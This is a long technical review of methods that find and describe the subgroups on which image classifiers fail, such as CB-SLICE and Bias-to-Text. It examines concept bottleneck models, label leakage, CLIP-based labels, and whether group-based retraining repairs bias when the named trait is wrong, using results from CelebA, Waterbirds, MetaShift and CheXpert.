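The score is poorly suited to finding causes of error because it gives little weight to confident mistakes. If the woman is wearing lipstick but the model gives that a probability of only 0.01, the same intervention scores 0.01 × 0.83, or about 0.008. A confident mistake about a decisive concept counts about thirty times less than a hesitant one. That may suit someone deciding which concepts to ask an expert about, but CB-SLICE is meant to find causes of error and already has the true concept labels. It could set each concept to its true value and count how often the class prediction becomes correct.

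The second step groups the errors. CB-SLICE converts each selected concept's probability p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.99. Like Domino, it then fits a mixture model, but it uses these logits instead of CLIP's vectors and includes only the misclassified images. Two extra terms in the training objective favour groups whose images share true and predicted concept values. One group might consist of images of women wearing lipstick where the model predicts no lipstick.

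The third step names each group. CB-SLICE sets each concept to present and to absent and measures how much an image's probabilities of group membership change, weighting the two results as in the first step. The concepts that cause the largest average change become the group's description. For each concept, the output also gives the model's prediction (present or absent) and whether it was correct, as in "no lipstick, wrongly predicted", which is much more useful than a keyword alone.

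However, this last score measures the effect on group membership, not on the predicted class. A concept such as "smiling" could separate one group of errors from another but have little effect on whether the model predicts a man or a woman. The first step makes this less likely, but up to 20 of the 39 concepts in CelebA can pass it.

### How well it finds known error groups

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and MNIST-Sum, four datasets with known error groups. In CelebA, the model predicts a person's sex. MetaShift has photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. They compared CB-SLICE mainly with Domino, HiBug2, GEORGE and Spotlight. GEORGE clusters a network's internal features within each class, and Spotlight looks for dense regions where the network's loss is high.

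The main measure was again Precision@10, the fraction of a slice's top ten images that belong to a given known error group. It was calculated for the slice that best matched each group, then averaged over the groups.

| Dataset and model | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary network | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 | – |
| Waterbirds, sequential concept model | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
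| Waterbirds, joint concept model | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| CelebA, ordinary network | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | – |
| CelebA, sequential concept model | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| CelebA, joint concept model | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

CB-SLICE has no results for the ordinary networks because they have no concepts. It has the highest score in every row for the concept models, and replacing the image network barely changed its scores on Waterbirds.

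Konforti and colleagues think the advantage probably comes from grouping only the errors. Their accuracy figures for Waterbirds allow an estimate of how much this helps. The sequential model misclassified about 84 waterbirds, of which 23 were on land, and about 31 landbirds, of which 28 were on water. Someone who sorted these errors by true class and drew ten at random from each class would score about 0.59 on average, far better than GEORGE, HiBug2 or Spotlight and not very far below CB-SLICE's 0.78.

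The CelebA result is more impressive. Only about 13% of the men the sequential model missed were blond, so sorting by class would do little to find them. CB-SLICE averaged 0.92 over two groups, so it must have reached at least 0.84 on blond men.

CB-SLICE also had more information than most of its competitors. Its concept labels include blond hair, lipstick and the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which are the attributes that define the known groups. HiBug2 also received true concept labels in this test, but Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight did not use any. The results in the table therefore reflect the value of good labels as well as that of the method.

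In the CelebA test, Konforti and colleagues describe the second known group as women with heavy make-up, but in their accuracy figures the models fail on women without lipstick. The description is probably a slip, since there is little point in searching for a group that the models handle well.

*SliceLens* (2025) criticises current benchmarks for slice discovery because their artificial error groups do not reflect how models really fail. Waterbirds and MNIST-Sum are open to that criticism because their creators planted the groups.

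### Are the explanations better?

The scores in the table measure how well each method groups images. Konforti and colleagues compare the explanations by eye, using examples that include the slice of women for which other explainers returned "native" and "man". These examples show some advantages of working with concepts, but they can't show how often CB-SLICE's own descriptions are right.

The advantage is clearest when the model adds two digits. In one slice, the model misread the right-hand digit 3 as a 2. In another, it read both digits correctly as 2 but still got the sum wrong, because the training set contained only 25 images of that pair, compared with 250 of most others. The first problem calls for more varied images of the digit 3, and the second for more examples of the pair. A keyword from a captioner would probably not distinguish these two problems.

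One slice of blond men resembles the second case. The model predicted their concepts correctly, including "blond hair" and "no big nose", but classified them as women. This combination occurs in about 1.5% of the men and 22% of the women, so the second stage's training examples of it were mostly women.

The Waterbirds example is harder to interpret. For a slice of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, CB-SLICE's explanation was that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the images labelled "medium size" show waterbirds, so this mistake would push the model towards the wrong class. Konforti and colleagues add that the model gets about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background alone does not determine the error.

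That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted the wrong size. The first stage computes every concept from the whole image, and about 95% of waterbirds in the training data are on water, so this stage could have learned to predict "medium size" partly from the water. The labels may encourage this, because Konforti and colleagues followed Koh and colleagues in giving all birds of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote. A bird's size is also hard to judge from a cut-out pasted onto a new background. If the water led to the wrong size, a word like "ocean" would describe the earlier cause, and "medium size" would describe an intermediate step. To test this, someone could paste the same bird onto land and check whether the predicted size changes.

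### Concepts that don't mean what their names suggest

Doubts about the first stage arose soon after the name "concept bottleneck model" did. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heat maps and similar methods to find which parts of an image determined each concept, and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

A related problem is leakage, in which a predicted concept carries information that the true concept does not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses one form of it as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information. This means the predicted concept Ĉ gives more information about the class Y than the true concept C does. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate leakage with a model that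 predicts sex from CelebA photographs and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The example is not a measurement, but it shows how a description with the word "young" could have nothing to do with age.

Leakage is especially likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not among the concepts, so the model may store clues about it under a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

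Konforti and colleagues rounded each concept to present or absent to reduce leakage. This helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites earlier evidence that leakage still occurs with such concepts, though more weakly. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible by definition only when each concept is either present or absent and the two stages are trained independently. CB-SLICE's models met the first condition, but their two stages were not trained independently.

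Even without leakage, an explanation can only use terms from the concept list. CelebA has a label for pale skin but none for dim lighting. A model might misclassify women in dim photographs because it fails to recognise their pale skin. CB-SLICE might then return "no pale skin", and a reader could conclude that the model fails on women with darker skin. Although the phrase would come from the model's own concepts, the explanation would still attribute a lighting problem to a trait of the women. An attentive reader could see from the label that the prediction was wrong, but not that the lighting was the cause.

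The opposite mistake is also possible because CelebA has no label for race. A failure on a racial group could appear only through other concepts, such as "big nose", or not at all. People chose these categories and decided which faces fit them, and other people might have made different choices. Domino's phrase list has the same kind of influence, but a user can change it in minutes, while changing the concepts means relabelling the images and retraining the model.

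### The concepts for cats and dogs

MetaShift came with labels for indoor and outdoor scenes but none for features of the animals. Konforti and colleagues added these using the automatic method from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). In the original method, the language model GPT-3 lists features for each class, and CLIP scores how well each feature fits each image.

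Konforti and colleagues took their list of concepts from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025). GPT-4o had generated part of the list, including "floppy ears" and "slit pupils". The rest came from an older general list of textures, objects and scenes, and Enouen and Galhotra had removed some unsuitable entries by hand. CLIP then labelled which of these concepts each photograph contained.

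The MetaShift concepts therefore depend on a language model and an image-text encoder, the same kinds of auxiliary model that Domino uses. CB-SLICE still takes its description from the classifier's concepts, but the classifier learned what those concepts look like from CLIP. CB-SLICE also had its smallest advantage on MetaShift. It scored 0.82 on the sequential model, compared with 0.83 for GEORGE, and 0.91 on the joint model, compared with 0.86 for Domino. Poorer concept labels could explain this, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

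An error in recognising floppy ears harms no one, but the same method can produce demographic concepts. Enouen and Galhotra also built a hair-colour model for CelebA with concepts scored by CLIP. Its strongest concepts included "male face" for dark hair and "female face" for blond hair. An intervention could show that such a model depends on its "male face" score, but not that the score measures sex. If short hair affects that score, as it can affect the CLIP score for "man", the classifier itself contains the misleading association.

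Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured what such labels can do. They used images of simple shapes for which the true colours, textures and shapes are known:

| Concept labels used in training | Accuracy on the concepts | Accuracy on the class |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% |

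Random errors do little damage because they largely cancel out in training, but errors that depend on the image, such as labeling a boat wherever there is water, do not. The second stage can learn to work with the wrong concepts, so high class accuracy does not show that the concepts are right. CLIP learned mainly from web images, so it may well do better on photographs than on these shapes.

Another test suggests that the problem extends beyond artificial images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced several models' predicted concepts with the true ones. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, this should raise its accuracy or at least not lower it. Accuracy rose for three of the models but fell sharply for the label-free one.

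### Explaining a network that already exists

Most classifiers in use are ordinary networks, so a user would have to build a concept model before CB-SLICE could explain anything. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge the extra work, but reply that researchers increasingly train separate models just to analyse failures, that concept models are catching up with ordinary networks in accuracy, and that a user can build one on top of an existing network.

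The computing time is indeed modest. At the reported speed of about three milliseconds per batch of 32 images, 400 passes over the CelebA training set would take less than two hours. The labels are a much bigger obstacle, because the training set has about 6.3 million of them, covering 39 concepts for each of 162,770 images.

A separately trained concept model may also fail on different people than the network the user cares about does. In Konforti and colleagues' test, the ordinary network correctly classified 95.6% of blond men as men, compared with 76.9% for the sequential concept model and 69.8% for the joint one. On indoor dogs in MetaShift, the ordinary network was right 76.0% of the time and the concept models 48.0% and 42.0%. An accurate explanation of the concept model's errors could therefore describe a weakness that the ordinary network hardly has.

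Building on the existing network should reduce this mismatch. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) leaves the network unchanged, finds a direction in its internal features for each concept using 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and trains a simple second stage on the resulting concept scores. For skin lesions, eight concepts gave an AUROC of 0.947, close to the original network's 0.963. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. The concept model was therefore wrong where the original network was right on at least 18 of every 100 images, which is more than a third of the concept model's errors.

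Yuksekgonul and colleagues can recover most of the lost accuracy by adding a direct path from the network's internal features to the class, which brings accuracy to 68.0% on CIFAR-100. But that path bypasses the concepts, so CB-SLICE could not trace an error that arises there. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid a direct path and still get 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Their method works with any network and doesn't need a dataset with concept labels, but it relies on GPT-3 and CLIP to supply them.

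For photographs of people, the version with hand-labelled examples looks like the better choice. For 39 concepts it would take about 3,900 labels, plus labels for the misclassified images that CB-SLICE groups. The examples should resemble the images the classifier has to handle. When Schmalwasser and colleagues learned the concepts for their shapes from abstract patterns instead, the concept predictions were 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% on the shapes.

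## Repairing a classifier on the strength of a description

Bias-to-Text uses the keyword that describes a classifier's failures to help fix them. CLIP sorts the training images into groups by that keyword, and the classifier is then retrained with more weight on the failing group. This works very well when the keyword is right. When a group is based on the wrong trait, the evidence suggests that retraining does little or nothing for the people it should help, and it can make the classifier slightly worse.

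### From a keyword to training groups

Each training image goes into the group whose phrase CLIP places closest to it. In the hair-colour task, Kim and colleagues used phrases containing "man" or "male", such as "a photo of a man", for one group and the same templates without those words for the other. Someone therefore counts as a man if adding either word moves the phrase closer to the photograph. Combining this with the hair label gives four groups: blond men, blond women, and men and women who are not blond.

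The simplest way to use the groups is resampling, which draws equally from each group in every batch. Images of blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set. With four groups, resampling raises their share to 25%, so the network trains on each of these images about 29 times as often.

Group DRO adjusts the weights during training. It minimises

max over g of E[loss | group g],

the average loss of whichever group is worst off. In practice, it multiplies each group's weight q_g by exp(η · loss_g) after every batch, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and trains on the weighted sum of the group losses. With η = 0.01, a group whose loss stays at 1.0 gains a factor of about 2.5 over 100 batches on a group whose loss stays at 0.1.

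Neither method can treat two images in the same group differently. If a group contains both images that should appear more often in training and images that reinforce the shortcut, giving the group more weight increases the influence of both.

### When the keyword is right

Kim and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with group DRO, using the groups CLIP had assigned. They took the comparison figures from an earlier paper. Just Train Twice, one of the comparison methods, needs no group names for training. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong.

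| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.5% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO, Bias-to-Text groups | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO, annotated groups | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

The keyword groups did as well as the dataset's own annotations, and they lowered average accuracy on CelebA by less than two points. Kim and colleagues suggest that annotation errors might explain why their groups did slightly better, but the 0.4-point difference on CelebA is smaller than the variation between training runs.

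They also tried cat and dog images from MetaShift, where the keywords were "street" and "parked" for cats and "room" and "sleeping" for dogs. In the mildest of three settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.0% to 74.5%, compared with 77.8% with annotated groups. With ten classes, the gain averaged only about two points over the three settings, and using annotated groups raised accuracy only slightly more.

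In all these tests, the researchers knew which bias they were looking for, and CLIP could recognise the groups easily. The training sets for CelebA and Waterbirds also had enough exceptions to learn from. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used harsher conditions, with 800 training images and 200 validation images in most of its datasets. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is nearly useless for choosing when to stop training or how strongly to penalise large weights. Even with a correct keyword, it may not be possible to repair a classifier using a small dataset.

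### The right trait in the wrong groups

Bias-to-Text combines the keyword with the class label, which turns out to be essential. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, tested what happens without the label. They trained models to classify tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. In the data, toxic labels correlate with features of minority dialects, and models learn this correlation. About 60% of the tweets in African American English are labelled "abusive", compared with 18% of those in White-aligned English.

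Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 34.3%. Resampling by dialect and label raised it to 55.4%, but resampling by dialect alone lowered it to 26.1%. Group DRO reached 56.0% using both dialect and label, and 35.2% using dialect alone.

Dialect was the right trait to look at, but giving more weight to all tweets in African American English keeps the abusive share of those tweets at 60%, and the model just trains on the skewed group more often. Resampling by dialect raises that group's share of the training data from 12% to 25%, which may be why it did worse than no repair.

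For CelebA, Zhou and colleagues deliberately mixed the four natural groups into two. Worst-group accuracy was 40.1% with ordinary training, about 86% with group DRO on the natural groups, and 43% to 46% with group DRO on the mixed groups. Average accuracy with the mixed groups stayed at about 96%, so someone watching only the average would not have noticed that the repair had failed. But few people would form such groups by accident, and the tweet experiment is closer to a mistake someone might make.

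### The wrong trait

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, studied the mistake that matters most for demographic descriptions. They modelled their experiments on the chest X-ray case, where drains explained much of a gap between men and women. Each dataset has an attribute A, which the classifier learns to use as a shortcut, and an attribute S, which only shows the disparity.

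| Dataset | Task | A, the shortcut | S, where the disparity shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd digit | background colour | colour of the digit |
| CheXpert | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex |
| CelebA | blond or not | perceived gender | smiling |
| Civil Comments | toxic or not | mention of gender | mention of religion |

In the training data, A matches the label in 95% of the examples with S = 0 and 80% of those with S = 1. In the test data, A is independent of the label.

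This arrangement makes S appear to cause the errors. On data like the training set, a classifier that ignores the task and copies A would be right for 95% of one S group and 80% of the other, a gap of 15 points. If the same examples are split by A, the classifier is right for 87.5% of both groups, so there is no gap even though A causes every error.

The trained classifiers behaved similarly. On the CheXpert validation images, accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the balanced test images, the gaps were 5.2 and 22.0 points. In all four datasets, the validation gap was larger for S than for A, so anyone who chose which attribute to repair by comparing validation gaps would have chosen the wrong one.

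An explainer that examines one class at a time, as Bias-to-Text does, has a better chance. Among healthy patients, the copying classifier fails only on those with a pacemaker, which a suitable captioner could mention. Its failures among patients with fluid around the lungs are harder to describe, because they occur only in patients without a pacemaker and captions seldom mention what is absent.

Alloula and colleagues then tried four repair methods on each dataset: resampling, group DRO, a network with a separate output layer for each group, and a method that makes the internal features of the groups more alike. Grouping by S harmed performance on the balanced test set in 10 of the 16 combinations. They report no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two unaccounted for. The largest drop was 0.14 in AUC, for the feature-aligning method on digits.

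The next table gives accuracy for the worse-off S group, averaged over the four datasets and over resampling and group DRO. In CheXpert, that group is the sex on which the classifier is less accurate.

| Groups used for the repair | Accuracy, worse-off S group | Gap between S groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| S | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| S and label | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| A | 0.696 | 0.074 |
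| Random | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| A and label | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| A, S and label | 0.792 | 0.020 |

The fall from 0.705 to 0.694 is less than half the standard deviation between runs. The larger loss is the improvement the S group never gets. Averaged over the four datasets, grouping by A and the label raised that group's accuracy by more than seven points, and grouping by all three variables raised it by almost nine. Grouping by S alone did no better than grouping at random.

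The researchers chose S themselves and used no explainer in these experiments. Nobody seems to have retrained a classifier on a wrong demographic keyword that an explainer returned. But once the groups are formed, the training method doesn't use information about where their names came from, so the result should also hold for a keyword that describes S.

### Why weighting by the wrong trait does nothing

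The three binary variables (label, S and A) divide the data into eight cells. In the balanced test data, each cell holds 12.5% of the examples. The training data are symmetric between the two labels, so each row below stands for two cells with the same share:

| Cell | Training data | After resampling by S | After resampling by A and label | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, A matches the label | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.57% | 12.5% |
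| S = 0, A does not match | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.00% | 12.5% |
| S = 1, A matches the label | 20.00% | 20.00% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
| S = 1, A does not match | 5.00% | 5.00% | 20.00% | 12.5% |

Resampling by S changes nothing, because the two S groups are already the same size. Group DRO can give one group more weight, but even if it gave the S = 0 group none, A would still match the label in 80% of the remaining examples, so copying A would remain a good strategy. If the groups are instead based on A and the label, A matches the label in half of the reweighted examples, so copying it is no better than guessing.

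Alloula and colleagues measure how far the reweighted data are from the balanced data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the training data, with two cells per row, it is

2 × 0.125 × [ln(0.125/0.2375) + ln(0.125/0.0125) + ln(0.125/0.2) + ln(0.125/0.05)] = 0.527.

It stays at 0.527 when the groups are S, S and label, A alone, or random. Grouping by A and the label cuts it to

2 × 0.125 × [ln(0.125/0.1357) + ln(0.125/0.05) + ln(0.125/0.1143) + ln(0.125/0.2)] = 0.113.

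The paper writes the divergence in the opposite order, from the training data to the balanced data. That order would give about 0.344 for the training data and 0.098 after resampling by A and the label, so the published figures must come from the order used here. Both orders lead to the same conclusion.

The remaining divergence of 0.113 comes from S. After the repair, most of the examples in which A does not match the label have S = 1, so among examples with the same A, S is still correlated with the label. Grouping by all three variables removes this correlation and brings the divergence to zero. It also gave the best accuracy in the table.

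Groupings with lower divergence tended to have better test performance, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in magnitude. These correlations are less precise than they sound, because nearly all of the 15 groupings have a divergence close to either 0.527 or 0.113. They therefore mostly compare groupings that separate A and the label to those that do not.

The calculation explains why grouping by S fails to help, but not why it sometimes harms. If the mix of examples doesn't change, performance shouldn't either. Alloula and colleagues think the repair methods are simply worse than ordinary training on the same data. Their settings may also have contributed, because they were tuned for ordinary training and then used for every method. The weight penalty was 0.0001, while Kim and colleagues used 0.1 for group DRO on CelebA. Better settings might reduce the harm, but grouping by S would still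 not help.

By the same arithmetic, a description that names a stand-in for the real cause can still support a repair if its groups pick out the exceptions. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, groups based on lipstick worked fairly well in place of groups based on sex. Lipstick separates most men from most women, so blond people without lipstick include nearly all the blond men. In the experiments of Alloula and colleagues, by contrast, the exceptions make up at most 20% of any group based on S and the label.

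### Are nonsensical keywords harmless?

Kim and colleagues argue that a bad keyword does no damage. They write that keywords with high CLIP scores describe real minorities, and that a nonsensical keyword only splits the images at random, which should not affect group DRO. They tested this on CelebA by adding the meaningless keyword "face" to "man". Worst-group accuracy was 90.0% with both keywords and 90.4% with "man" alone.

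Kim and colleagues' test kept the keyword "man", so it shows only that an extra, useless split does not spoil groups that are already right. Alloula and colleagues found the same when they randomly split each group based on A and the label in two (0.778 against 0.779). To test whether a bad keyword is harmless on its own, Kim and colleagues would have had to replace "man" with "face". Alloula and colleagues did run that kind of test and found that random groups generally made performance worse.

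The argument also doesn't cover keywords that make sense but name the wrong trait. As in the short-hair example, "man" can get a high CLIP score even when the classifier does equally well on men and women. The groups would then not be random, but they wouldn't be useful either.

On CelebA, even a meaningless keyword might seem to work. Only 15% of the training images show blond people. Suppose the keyword splits each hair class at random, and resampling then draws equally from the four groups. Half of the images used in training now show blond people. Among men, the share who are blond rises from 2% to about 11%, compared with 50% for the correct groups. Worst-group accuracy could well improve, and a user might credit the keyword for a gain that came from balancing the hair classes. Random groups could not help in this way on the datasets of Alloula and colleagues, because the classes were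 already balanced. A fair test of a keyword therefore needs a comparison run that balances only the classes.

### Noisy labels for the right group

Choosing the wrong trait is a different problem from choosing the right trait and getting some of its labels wrong. Alloula and colleagues corrupted up to half of the labels for A and for the class-based groups built on it. The performance of resampling and group DRO began to suffer once the noise exceeded 10%. Even with 50% noise, accuracy for the worse-off S group was 0.741, compared with 0.705 under ordinary training and 0.694 with perfectly clean labels for S. The divergence also changed little, rising from 0.113 to 0.118 for group DRO and to 0.189 for resampling.

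This is good news for keyword groups, since CLIP will always put some images in the wrong group. If the keyword is right, a user can probably accept a fair number of mistakes. Checking whether the trait is right may be a better use of time than correcting individual labels.

The two methods that change the network, however, were less robust to noise, and the one with separate output layers seemed sensitive even to low levels of it. The noise was also random, whereas CLIP's mistakes depend on the image. If CLIP labelled 2% of the 22,880 blond women in CelebA's training set as men, they would make up a quarter of the "blond men" group. If those women all had short hair, the group would partly represent short hair instead of sex. This might do no harm, or even help, but experiments with random noise cannot show its effect.

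Group DRO also puts each image in exactly one group, so it cannot represent uncertainty about group labels. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, extend it by giving each image a probability of belonging to each group. This would suit labels from CLIP, whose similarity scores indicate which images are borderline. The usual procedure discards that information when it assigns each image to the nearest phrase.

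### Repairs that need no name

A user who doubts the description can try a method that does not depend on one. Just Train Twice is the obvious choice, but users still need the data divided into groups to decide which version of the model to keep. When Alloula and colleagues chose the version by overall accuracy instead, Just Train Twice improved on ordinary training only for digits.

The choice of groups had a less predictable effect here. On CheXpert, choosing the model by its results for each sex gave an AUC of 0.791, against 0.740 for ordinary training. Choosing by pacemaker and diagnosis gave the same 0.791, so both methods probably selected the same model. Choosing by pacemaker alone gave 0.695. A wrong trait does less damage when it is used only to choose among a few finished models, because the chosen model may be good anyway.

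The reproducibility study had the most consistent success with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. This method edits each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a person then judges whether the correct label has changed as well. If the edit only altered something irrelevant, such as a watermark, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. The classifier thus trains on its own mistakes without anyone having to name a group.

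The method requires a lot of computing and many judgements by eye. In the experiments, a second model trained on balanced data made these judgements in place of a person. The method also relies on an image generator, another auxiliary model that may have its own biases.

### Collecting data for the wrong group

Another common response to a description such as "women" or "older patients" is to collect more images of those people. Later work from the same research group suggests that this often helps little. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments.

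For some groups, their share of the fine-tuning data made no difference to performance. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data included only older patients or none. But a skin-image model was almost ten points less accurate on images from one source when it was trained on none from that source. Neither poor initial performance on a group nor the group's rarity in the original training data reliably predicted whether more data from that group would help.

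What did predict it was how differently the model represents the groups. Take examples with the same label and compare the model's internal features for the two groups. If the total variation distance between them is at most ε (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap), then two versions of the model's last layer, trained on different mixes of the groups, satisfy

|Acc₁(group) − Acc₂(group)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|,

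where the last term is the difference in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and equal overall accuracy, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most four points. A user can estimate ε from images that already have group labels, before paying for new ones.

In tests of this approach on two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by about three points.

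The study found that collecting data by demographic group brought little benefit, at least for the models and tasks it tested. A misleading keyword would probably lead someone to waste money on such data, though this is an inference. The effects were much stronger when the researchers trained whole networks than when they adjusted only the last layer. They warn that people could misuse such findings to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups, and that a result for "white" and "non-white" may hide differences within both groups.

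Collecting data for the wrong group can also help by accident. If short hair causes the errors and many of the newly photographed women have short hair, the classifier will improve. The main drawback is then inefficiency, because a smaller set of photographs chosen for short hair would have improved it more.

### The cause stays, and the gap may close

A classifier still relies on its shortcut after a repair aimed at the wrong trait. The experiments on A and S show this with planted shortcuts, and the chest X-rays show it in a real case, where balancing the training data by sex left the gap in place. Patients without a chest drain, who most need a diagnosis, would still get worse results, whatever their sex.

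The gap can also close without any repair. The classifier that copies A is right for 95% and 80% of the two S groups on data like its training set. On the balanced test set, it is right for exactly 50% of both, so the gap is zero although the classifier is useless. Olesen and colleagues saw a milder effect when they made drains equally common among men and women in their test set. The difference between the sexes was no longer significant, although they had not changed the classifier. A team that had just retrained its model and happened to test it on such data could easily mistake this result for a successful repair.

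A repair can also close a gap by making the classifier worse for the group that was better off. Olesen and colleagues warn that methods which blindly equalise groups often do this. If CLIP assigns the groups for both the repair and the test, a mistake in how it labels men affects both. The retrained classifier might do better on the people CLIP labels as men, with most of the improvement coming from short-haired women mislabelled as men.

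No published case seems to show a team declaring a disparity fixed because of a wrong keyword, so this danger is supported only by argument. Using labels from people instead of CLIP would expose much of the problem. A user should report accuracy for each group as well as the difference between groups, and should include groups based on rival explanations, such as hats, lighting or hair length. In the CheXpert experiment, the test gap between the sexes was only 5 points before any repair, and the 22-point gap appeared only when the patients were split by whether they had a pacemaker.
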